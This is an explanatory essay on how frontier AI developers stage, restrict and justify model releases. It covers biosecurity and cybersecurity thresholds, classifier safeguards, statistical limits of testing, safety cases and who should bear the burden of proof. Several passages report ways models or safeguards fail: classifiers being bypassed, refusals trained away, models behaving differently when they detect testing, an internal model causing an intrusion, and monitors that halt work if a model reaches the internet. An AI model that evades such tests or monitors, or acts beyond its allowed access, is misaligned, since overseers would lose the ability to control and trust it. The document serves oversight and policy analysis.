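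Anthropic originally grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on laboratory biosafety levels. ASL-3 was for models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI has a similar "High" rating for models that could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. Its top rating, "Critical", requires safeguards during development as well as at release.

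Tests often leave it unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. A company that adds extra safeguards only after tests show danger will release such a model with ordinary protection. In 2025, both companies instead added the safeguards unless tests ruled danger out, so models with unclear results got the stronger protection.

Anthropic went first, releasing Claude Opus 4 on May 22. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, it explained that it had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold, but could not clearly rule this out as it had for every earlier model. In one trial, people using Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people with only the internet.

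The company called the decision precautionary and provisional. It added classifiers, programs that check conversations as they happen and block a narrow range of weapons questions. It also used more than 100 security controls to protect the weights from theft, including a limit on how fast data could leave the servers that held them. On the same day, it released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the lower standard because it could still rule out the danger for that model.

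OpenAI made a similar decision on July 17 for ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and operate a computer. In the system card, the safety report that developers publish with a new model, OpenAI rated the agent High while acknowledging that there was no definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. One program picked out conversations about biology, a second judged whether the content was dangerous, and OpenAI could suspend the accounts of people who kept trying to get it.

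Both companies put their models on sale at once and withheld only the answers about weapons. Those stayed blocked unless the company could show they were safe. The release threshold helps explain why this was an easy precaution. Blocking a narrow set of questions gives up little benefit, so a small chance of catastrophe is enough to justify it, though the same chance might not justify withholding the whole model. Biologists whose legitimate questions resemble dangerous ones lose the most.

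The precaution soon became routine. In December 2025, a brief Bloomberg item, *OpenAI* (Coulton, 2025), reported that the company was planning as though each new model could pose a High risk. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first Critical rating, given to its model Astra for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This time OpenAI had concluded that the danger was real, but it still planned to release the model with stronger safeguards, so even the highest rating sets conditions on release rather than banning it.

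OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the evidence behind the company's risk assessments, including model tests, outside research, expert advice, incidents and market analyses. The company estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. These estimates correspond to *H* and *p* in the threshold formula, so an outsider could in principle check the decision if the company published them.

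### The promise Anthropic dropped

In early versions of its policy, Anthropic promised to stop training a model that crossed a danger threshold if the company lacked the required safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026 with the policy's third version. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company argued that the world might be less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on. The new version puts more weight on regular reports about the overall risk from all of Anthropic's models, and no longer uses the ASLs as thresholds.

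The essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* defends looser commitments, arguing that AI changes quickly and that a company that binds itself years in advance may spend effort on rules that no longer make anyone safer. It also acknowledges that flexible policies give a company more room to talk itself into a bad decision. Anthropic's next big release decision provided some support for both points.

### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

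Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives the company's account of that decision. Early signs in training suggested a large jump in ability. For the first time, Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing a model's behavior before letting most of its staff use it, to check that it wouldn't damage the company's systems. The model passed, and staff began using it on February 24. Testing then showed that it could independently find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers.

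On April 7 Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available because the model's cybersecurity skills were dual-use. Instead, it offered the model through Project Glasswing to organizations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only.

Anthropic withheld the model as a matter of judgment. According to a footnote, its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this. Under the policy, Anthropic assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and judged them all low. It dealt with cyberattacks separately.

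This is fairly good evidence for the essay's view that a policy written in advance will miss some dangers. It also shows how little outsiders can rely on the policy. Anthropic was never obliged to impose the restriction, so nobody could have held the company to it. A different chief executive with the same test results could have released the model the next day without breaking the policy.

Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start, but Anthropic set no date for it to end. The program grew from a small group of partners to several hundred organizations, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*.

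### One model in two forms

Two months later, Anthropic launched Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the release describes the safeguards that separated the two models, including new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.

When one of these classifiers detects a restricted subject in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Software developers who connect to Fable directly get a refusal with a reason, unless they have turned on the same fallback. Fable therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests. If the classifiers always worked, Fable would add almost no risk in these subjects, because people could already use Opus 4.8. The added risk depends on how often people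 get past the classifiers. The government and Anthropic argued about this after Amazon's researchers got past them.

Anthropic wrote that it had put robustness and coverage first in order to launch sooner, and would make the classifiers more precise later. It accepted more false alarms to reduce misses. That is sensible when the possible harm is large, but the early launch meant worse answers for people with harmless questions about chemistry or computer security.

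The company found biology harder to judge. It couldn't say with full confidence whether the model could help people with basic training make known weapons, so it treated the model as if it could. It decided that the model fell short of the threshold for new kinds of weapons, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than before.

Anthropic had also changed that second threshold since April. The April version covered any model that could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team with expert support to make weapons that could do far more harm than past catastrophes. Anthropic warned at the time that many models already met this definition if it was read literally, and that it would probably revise it. By June, the threshold covered only models that could replace scarce, world-leading experts. Anthropic believed that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help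 well-resourced attackers, so the model would probably have crossed the April threshold.

The revision may well describe the danger better, and Anthropic added biology safeguards even though it thought the model didn't reach the new threshold. But under a company policy, the developer writes the standard, supplies the evidence and decides whether the evidence meets the standard. If the developer revises a threshold when a model is close to it, outsiders can't easily tell whether the change clarifies the threshold or loosens it.

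The split also does not protect against theft of the weights, which would be the same whether or not Fable was on sale. Anthropic wrote that a determined attempt by a sophisticated, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of getting the model's biological abilities without safeguards, though it did not think states were making this a priority.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, describes another model released in the same two forms.

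### The November 2026 delays

On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that described several delays. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a passage that includes two of them. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the paragraph on the third, which concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from a huge body of text.

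| What Anthropic delayed | Reason | How long |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Its misuse classifiers were not good enough for more capable models | Until the classifiers improve |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | It needed more testing, monitoring and controls | While that work continued |
| Pretraining of the next model | It wanted better security for the weights and better alignment | At least six weeks, from November to January |

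Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the training delay, and that Anthropic could extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. The company will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones.

Some news reports confused the six-week delay in training with the pause in releases, which has no end date. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, correctly applied the six weeks to training, and Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, led with the pause in releases. Johnson's opening applied the six weeks to the public release of the company's latest model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, also described the training delay as a pause in release, although she reported the training details correctly.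 A reader who confused the two would wrongly expect new models to go on sale again in January.

The three delays also guard against different dangers. Better classifiers protect against customers who misuse a model, and limits on internal use protect against a model that misbehaves inside the company. The training delay mainly guards against theft and the risks of a model that hasn't been trained yet.

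Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. He thought this estimate, which came from a model, was slightly too low. He expected the 14-day wait to have a larger effect. It might postpone fully automated AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout a period of very rapid progress.

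Lifland's figure is a poor measure of whether the delay served the purpose Anthropic gave for it. Six weeks spent making the weights harder to steal could be worthwhile even if the next model arrived on almost the same date. Nolan reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to security, alignment and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. Outsiders could judge the value of the delay only if Anthropic reported in January what had improved.

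A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished one round of pretraining and been about to use its computers for later stages anyway. Amodei's paragraph doesn't rule that out. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. That seems plausible if the company lied outright, but less so if the pause only coincided with its existing plans.

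### Whether staging is good for business

Some people suspected that GPT-2's restrictions were a publicity stunt, and later releases have drawn the same suspicion. TechCentral.ie noted that Anthropic launched Fable while preparing for a possible stock market listing. According to Nolan, its shares rose by about 7% after the November announcement, though investors may have been reacting to something else.

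Some of Fable's safeguards also protect Anthropic's business. One blocks attempts to copy the model by distillation, and another, a classifier, detects people using Fable to build frontier AI models. Anthropic said it did not want to speed up other developers who might lack adequate safeguards, but it also noted that its terms already forbade customers to build competing models. A company might add this classifier solely for safety or solely to protect its market share.

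Developers may also restrict access because computing power is limited. Anthropic included Fable in most subscriptions only until June 22. After that, subscribers had to pay with credits until Anthropic could make it a standard feature again, which looks more like rationing than a safety measure.

Anthropic gave up two months of general sales of Mythos Preview, although its own policy didn't require it to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that the company had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances leave it no choice.

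OpenAI has a committee that can overrule its commercial plans. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that it had formally asked for a delay twice and had often asked for more information before a final review. This suggests that the committee has some influence, though it's unclear from two requests whether it should have made more.

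Commercial pressure can also favor release. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, the Axios reporter Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. Employees told her they feared that executives would choose profit over safety and release too much. The same companies therefore face complaints that they exaggerate or ignore danger to sell models, and both complaints could be true of different decisions.

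Checking whether restrictions match the danger a developer cites is more useful than guessing at its motives. Anthropic released Fable after adding new classifiers and paused general releases when it found its classifiers inadequate, which fits its explanation. The check would be much stronger if an outsider had measured the classifiers both times against a standard set in advance.

### Models that stay inside

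According to Mills, many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want to stop training new models. Staff have also discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use only. The companies could then sell products made with these models, such as scientific results, without giving customers the models themselves.

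This would protect against misuse by customers, but a model can do harm without any customers, as the Hugging Face intrusion showed. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on hard problems for long periods. OpenAI gave access to a limited number of staff, then paused it when the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. IT Brief reports that the model remembered its instructions less reliably during long sessions. OpenAI changed the training, built new tests from the failures, and added a monitor that can pause a session until the user has reviewed it.

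A short review will often miss rare failures. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong once in 10,000 sessions, and reviewers examine 2,000 sessions in a day. They have about an 18% chance of seeing a failure. If staff then run 50,000 sessions in a month, they should expect about five. Internal use is therefore a much better test than the review, but the failures happen on the company's real systems. Anthropic had a similar experience with Mythos Preview, which passed its 24-hour review. Anthropic found problems in its own safety processes after using the model internally.

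In November OpenAI began to treat internal use as a separate release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, use by staff and use by outsiders, with a review before each wider stage. During research, models train without an internet connection. According to a Japanese-language report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), the work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

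OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before they continue reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, on a frontier model. This would make withholding the default for training itself. OpenAI admits that it can't yet make such arguments as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, and calls full safety cases a goal to work toward.

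Internal reviews have the same weakness as the release policies, because the company that wants to use the model also decides whether it passes. The temptation to pass it is probably greater for internal use, since staff can use a strong model to write code and do research from the first day, and customers don't know what they are missing. Anthropic and OpenAI would keep those benefits under an internal-only policy. Outside defenders would have to rely on whatever products or early access the companies chose to offer, even though an accident inside either company could reach the defenders' systems.

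## What tests of an AI model can show

OpenAI and Anthropic rely heavily on tests when they review a model before widening access to it, but tests are much better at showing danger than safety. One working attack on a well-protected server is enough to show that a model can write such attacks. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time.

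A model that fails a test by refusing to answer may still have the ability being tested. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss. On a test that asked how to create biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. OpenAI then trained a copy to stop refusing and to do better at biology, and the copy beat the experts' score of roughly 20%.

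Successes need checking too, because a model may look up an answer instead of working it out. The same team therefore blocked websites with solutions to its hacking challenges. Most tests are also harmless stand-ins for the dangerous task, and a model that passes may still fail at the real task. But after those checks, one success is enough to show that a model has an ability, while a long series of failures only makes it less likely. The evidence an objector needs under a publish default is therefore easier to get than the evidence a developer needs under a withhold default.

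### Three kinds of test

In a capability test, testers try to get the best possible performance out of the model. In a human uplift trial, researchers give the model to some people and not to others, usually at random, and compare how well the two groups do. In a safeguard test, people try to get past the developer's protections.

| Test | Question | What a reassuring result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
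| Capability test | Can the model do the task? | Whether better tools or training would have drawn the ability out |
| Human uplift trial | Do people do better with the model than without it? | Whether more skilled people, or people with a newer model, would |
| Safeguard test | Can people get help that the developer meant to block? | Whether someone will find a method the testers missed |

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

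A result from one kind of test may not show what another kind would. Amazon's researchers showed that people could get past Fable 5's safeguards, but not how much those people could then do. A model can also pass a biology capability test without helping someone who has never handled a pipette.

### How much a clean run proves

Suppose testers make 300 attempts to get a forbidden answer, and the safeguards hold every time. If the safeguards fail at a rate *r*, the chance of *n* clean attempts in a row is

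(1 − r)^n.

If a model fails at least 1% of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials is at most about 5%. Testers who see none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. In general, if *n* independent trials produce no failures, testers can say with the same confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*.

To support a claim of "below 1 in 10,000", testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. Even that rate would allow up to 100 failures per million attempts. If testers see one failure in *n* trials, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, so they need about 475 trials to support "below 1%". If they repair the weakness, they have a new system and should start counting again.

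The limit doesn't give the probability that the system is safe, which also depends on the starting estimate. The limit is valid only if the trials are independent and resemble the attempts people will make after release. If 300 prompts are 30 tricks, each reworded ten times, the testers may have little more than 30 independent trials. A clean result would then support a failure rate below about 10%, not 1%.

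Tests on ordinary requests are less useful for predicting what attackers can do, because attackers learn. They adjust a prompt that nearly worked, keep the version that succeeds and share it. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 gets a dangerous answer. Someone who runs a program to try 10,000 different prompts has about a 63% chance of finding at least one that works, and that prompt may then work every time for everyone who has it. A clean run on ordinary requests shows how rarely ordinary users will get dangerous answers by accident. Testers can learn more about attackers by measuring how much time and skill a determined person needs to get such an answer. Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently than they would in use.

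### The novice laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of whether language models help beginners in a biology laboratory, which took place in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 used the internet alone, and the other 77 used the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions.

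The participants worked without guidance for eight weeks on five tasks that together modeled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged their work did not know which group anyone was in. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
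| Succeeded at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |

The difference on the main measure could easily be due to chance. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with models more than doubling the success rate or cutting it by about three quarters.

Other results suggested a modest benefit. The group with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks, they estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. But participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

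The tasks were much harder than the researchers expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard calculation, reliably detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take at least 500 people.

Supporters of either default, publishing or withholding, can cite this trial accurately. Models gave no significant help on the main measure, and the combined estimate makes very large effects unlikely. But the best estimate is positive, and the trial was too small to rule out a doubling.

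Whether the developer or the objector prevails depends on what they have to prove and how strongly. The combined analysis put the probability that models help at all with a typical task at 85.5%. An objector could therefore show that some help is more likely than not, but could not show it by the usual test of statistical significance. An objector who had to show that models at least double success could not meet even the "more likely than not" standard. A developer who had to rule out a doubling with 95% confidence would also fail.

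Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate. People with more training, or with specialized software connected to the models, might have gained more. But the researchers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, which someone acting alone would have to obtain.

### Newer models and other trials

The trial ended in August 2025, and by late 2026 the developers had replaced every model in it. It therefore provides little evidence about whether a current model would help. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites evidence that newer models can accurately guide a user through demanding virology work. It adds that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

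Novices have also gained much more from models on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, although it made no clear difference on long written answers about virology. A supporter of withholding can reasonably say that the laboratory trial is out of date. But better answers on a computer don't prove that novices would now succeed in the laboratory, and someone would have to repeat the trial to find out.

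Repeating the laboratory trial is expensive, particularly if it has to cover several kinds of weapon. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a study of an unreleased model, invited more than 7,000 people and got 527 usable teams. It divided them among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks, with three groups for each, so a typical group had about 44 teams, fewer than in the laboratory trial.

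Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from weaker evidence. The company compared how much its Beam model and Moonshot's Kimi K3 helped novices plan work on a dangerous virus. The trial was small, involved no laboratory work and produced no statistically significant result, and one outlier affected the scores. Reflection nevertheless concluded that neither model offers novices material help. Failing to find a difference between two models doesn't show that both are harmless. If K3 already gave substantial help, Beam could match it and be dangerous while adding almost no marginal risk.

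### Testing the worst case before publishing weights

The worst-case tests in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) examined whether attackers could train the larger model to reach the company's High rating in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. They also examined whether releasing that model would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models.

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill, good data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They first rewarded a copy of gpt-oss for complying with harmful requests, which reduced refusals to nearly zero. They then trained one version to solve biology problems using a web browser, and another on 264 hacking challenges.

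The biology version improved substantially, but it remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests. The cybersecurity training hardly helped. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, and its safety advisory group concluded that the retrained copies were too. On the second question, the company found that another open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most of the biology tests.

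This is much better evidence for release than a high refusal rate, because OpenAI tried to remove the refusals using its best training methods. An attacker might still do better. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools were simple. They also didn't put back the dangerous biology material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. And because they mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, any mistake in judging o3 would carry over to gpt-oss.

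The comparison of gpt-oss with other open models was more cautious. Only gpt-oss received extra training, so the comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss added.

A score based on one attempt can also understate the danger from someone who can keep trying. The team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per problem to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking challenges. A well-funded group could make that many attempts in private while searching a copy of some software, but failed attempts on a live system might expose the group.

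The tests also had to support a permanent decision, because released weights cannot be recalled. They estimated what an attacker could do with the methods of August 2025, but people can retrain the same weights years later with better methods. Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of open releases could reach a dangerous level of capability in small steps, much as Osterholm feared with the H5N1 papers.

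### Safety cases

A safety case connects results like these to a decision. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, borrows its definition from a British military standard: "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model can't do the dangerous thing. If the model can do it, the developer needs a control case, an argument that safeguards will keep people from misusing the model.

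*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) works through an argument of the second kind, breaking a broad claim into smaller ones that people can test. A much simplified version for a hosted model might go like this:

1. A novice would need many detailed answers from the model to get meaningful help with a weapon.
2. The safeguards block those answers unless the novice finds a bypass.
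3. Skilled testers took 60 hours on average to find one.
4. The developer can detect a new bypass and close it within a month.
5. Too few novices will therefore get enough help to push the risk above the agreed limit.

The third step is probably the weakest. The sixty-hour figure applies only to the testers the developer hired, and a more patient or talented attacker may need far less time. Once somebody posts a bypass online, the next person needs only a few minutes. The argument then relies on the fourth step, but a developer may not notice a bypass that its finder keeps private. The one-month reaction time in the published example is openly an arbitrary placeholder, so a real developer would have to justify its own figure.

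An argument can also be weak when each of its steps is fairly convincing. If the developer is 95% sure of each of the first four steps and the doubts are independent, it is only about 81% sure that all four hold. To be 99% sure of all four, it would need to be about 99.7% sure of each. Writing the steps down lets a critic dispute the 60-hour figure instead of arguing about whether the model is "safe", though the steps may still be wrong.

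### When models outgrow the tests

An argument that a model lacks a capability requires a test hard enough for the model to fail. If the model solves every task, the result shows the least it can do but sets no upper limit on its ability.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete. It rates each task by the time a human expert would need and reports the length at which the model succeeds about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could complete nearly all the available tasks, and many of the human times for the longest ones were guesses. If a release policy had set its limit at 24 hours, nobody could have said with confidence whether Opus 4.6 was under it.

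METR later added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Even so, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

Cost is one reason. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Having two specialists attempt every task would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the cost of designing the tasks.

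High reliability is even harder to measure. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that finding the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time would take many more tasks. By the 3/*n* rule, a model would have to complete about 300 comparable tasks without a mistake to support a claim of 99% reliability.

Some abilities also involve tasks whose answers a computer cannot check. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarizing a report by *MIT Technology Review*. Newer models still reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Such ratings depend on expert opinion, which is slow to collect, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on these tasks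 to remain hard to establish.

Test scores can also make a model look more capable than it is. Newsroom America notes that OpenAI's models did worse on real tasks from OpenAI employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original set, and that people disagree about what the gap means. A developer could cite the gap to discount an alarming score, but it is weak evidence that the model would fail when used by a real attacker, who may have more time, better tools and more chances to try again than the employees did.

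## Who should have to produce the proof

When tests can't settle whether an AI model is safe, the side with the burden of persuasion loses. In 2023, as outside groups began testing models for dangerous abilities, some evaluators thought a company should be free to release any model in which the testers had found nothing wrong. This put the burden on a few small teams, which had limited time and only the access the company gave them.

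Akash Wasil, Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed the reverse in *Affirmative Safety* (2024). Before developing or deploying a high-risk system, the developer would have to make a positive case that its risks stay below limits set by a regulator. The case could draw on how the model behaves in tests, what researchers find inside it and how the company trained it. It could also cover the company itself, including its security and emergency plans.

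Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) similarly argue in *Beyond the Binary* that developers should publish a model's weights only with credible evidence that people can manage the risks, and that more capable models should need stronger evidence. They add that the absence of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety.

The usual argument for such rules is that developers have the evidence, can produce more of it cheaply, and profit from release. Each premise is largely true, but none quite justifies requiring affirmative safety.

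### The developer has the evidence

A developer has the model's weights, the training records and unpublished test results. Outsiders can't examine what the developer doesn't show them, so it seems unfair to make them prove that the model is dangerous.

The US Supreme Court considered a similar complaint in *Schaffer*. Justice O'Connor accepted that schools know more than parents, but still left the burden of persuasion on the parents. She reasoned that Congress had already dealt with the imbalance by giving parents access to the school's records and a right to an independent evaluation. A legislature could do the same for AI by requiring developers to hand over their evidence while still requiring objectors to prove danger. Having better information is a good reason to give someone the burden of production, but a weaker reason to give them the burden of persuasion.

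Developers also lack some of the evidence needed to estimate marginal risk. An intelligence agency may know whether a hostile state already has a comparable model, and a hospital knows how long it needs to install a patch.

A better argument for placing both burdens on developers is that doing so gives them a reason to test their models. If objectors must prove danger, a developer that tests its own model mostly creates evidence against itself, whereas a developer that must prove safety can't release a model without testing it.

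A developer that has to prove its model is safe may report its test results selectively. Suppose a test misses 10% of dangerous models, and a developer can run five independent versions and report only the best result. A dangerous model then has a 41% chance of passing at least one of them. A regulator could prevent this by making developers register their tests in advance, as drug companies do with clinical trials.

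### Whether the burden amounts to a ban

The main objection to affirmative safety is that nobody knows what proof of safety would look like. A rule that developers must prove safety makes sense if some designs are known to be safe and the developer only has to show that it used one. No design for advanced AI is known to be safe. Critics say that if the standard is proof beyond a reasonable doubt, the rule is a ban on AI development.

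How hard it is for a developer to produce the proof depends on the standard. Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that a model causes serious harm in fewer than one session in a million. The developer would need about three million independent, realistic sessions without a failure, which is expensive but conceivable. If the regulator wants proof that no attacker will ever get past the safeguards, no developer can meet the standard, and the rule amounts to a ban. At the other extreme, a developer might only have to show that skilled people spent an agreed number of hours looking for problems and found none. Many models could pass that test, but passing would be much weaker evidence of safety.

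The kinds of evidence a regulator accepts also matter. Some researchers think checking a finished model for deception may be harder than training one that doesn't deceive, because the tester has to outwit the model. A regulator that accepts only behavioral tests might then be asking for the evidence that is hardest to produce. This is a good reason for Wasil and colleagues to accept evidence about training as well.

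Some people would welcome a ban, at least for a while. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project doubt that anyone is within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to make superintelligent AI safe. They want to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks fail, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing to China. This fallback reflects a common worry that careful developers will comply with a strict burden of proof and less careful ones will build the technology first.

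People who reject a ban often look for a regulator to copy. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Amodei based his June 2026 proposal for mandatory testing on the Federal Aviation Administration. Aviation is a more comfortable comparison than drug approval, because too much caution about aircraft mostly costs money, which passengers help pay, while too much caution about a drug can lead to deaths. An AI model that helps defend hospitals or discover treatments seems closer to the drug.

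### Who can afford the proof

A developer can usually test its own model more cheaply than anyone else can, since it has the computers, the staff and a working copy. But much of the cost is fixed. If a convincing safety case costs $20 million, that is 0.4% of a year's revenue for a company earning $5 billion and 40% for one earning $50 million. A university that wants to publish a model's weights may earn nothing from the model, and it would need stronger evidence than a company that hosts its model.

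Lawmakers can exempt small developers from having to produce the proof, but their models aren't necessarily less dangerous. Lawmakers could instead pay for testing when a developer can't afford it. The public would then carry part of the burden of production, but the developer still couldn't release the model if the results were unclear.

Newcomers are also at a disadvantage if they can't find out what they have to prove. In August 2026 the White House reviewed a framework for vetting frontier models with several large companies. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that it planned to keep the details private. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller laboratories were unhappy about this.

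### Who profits

A company that releases a model keeps the income, while people outside the company suffer much of any harm. It will therefore tend to release models too readily unless somebody makes it justify each release.

This reasoning fails if the company earns more by restricting access, which is possible in Commey's model. A burden of proof on release doesn't correct excessive restriction, because the company never has to justify withholding. A high burden may even benefit a company that sells hosted access, since competitors who publish weights have more to prove. Regulators could partly address this by requiring developers to give reasons when they refuse access to a hospital or another defender.

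In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raised a related concern about Amodei's call for slower AI development. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. A rule that helps the leading company can still be a good rule, but that company shouldn't decide how much proof its competitors must provide.

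### The unilateralist's curse

Often several people hold the same capability, and any of them can release it for everybody. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described how release happens too often if each holder acts on their own judgment, even if all of them want what is best for the world. The most optimistic holder effectively makes the decision, and that holder is also the most likely to have underestimated the danger.

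Suppose a capability is dangerous and each of *n* holders has an independent chance *e* of wrongly judging that release is safe. The chance that at least one of them releases it is

1 − (1 − e)^n.

If *e* is 5%, the chance that at least one holder is wrong is 5% with one holder, 23% with five, 40% with ten and 64% with twenty. The chance rises with the number of holders even though each holder's judgment is no worse.

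Physicists faced this problem in 1939. Leo Szilard asked colleagues not to publish measurements of the neutrons released in nuclear fission, because the results suggested that a bomb might be possible. Enrico Fermi, in New York, reluctantly agreed, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published anyway, so the others' restraint achieved very little.

The unilateralist's curse applies whether the default is to release or to withhold. Ten laboratories may each promise to withhold a model until they have shown that it is safe, but if each judges its own proof, a mistake by one is enough for an unsafe model to be released. To keep the whole group's chance of a wrongful release to 5%, each laboratory would have to cut its own error rate to about 0.5%.

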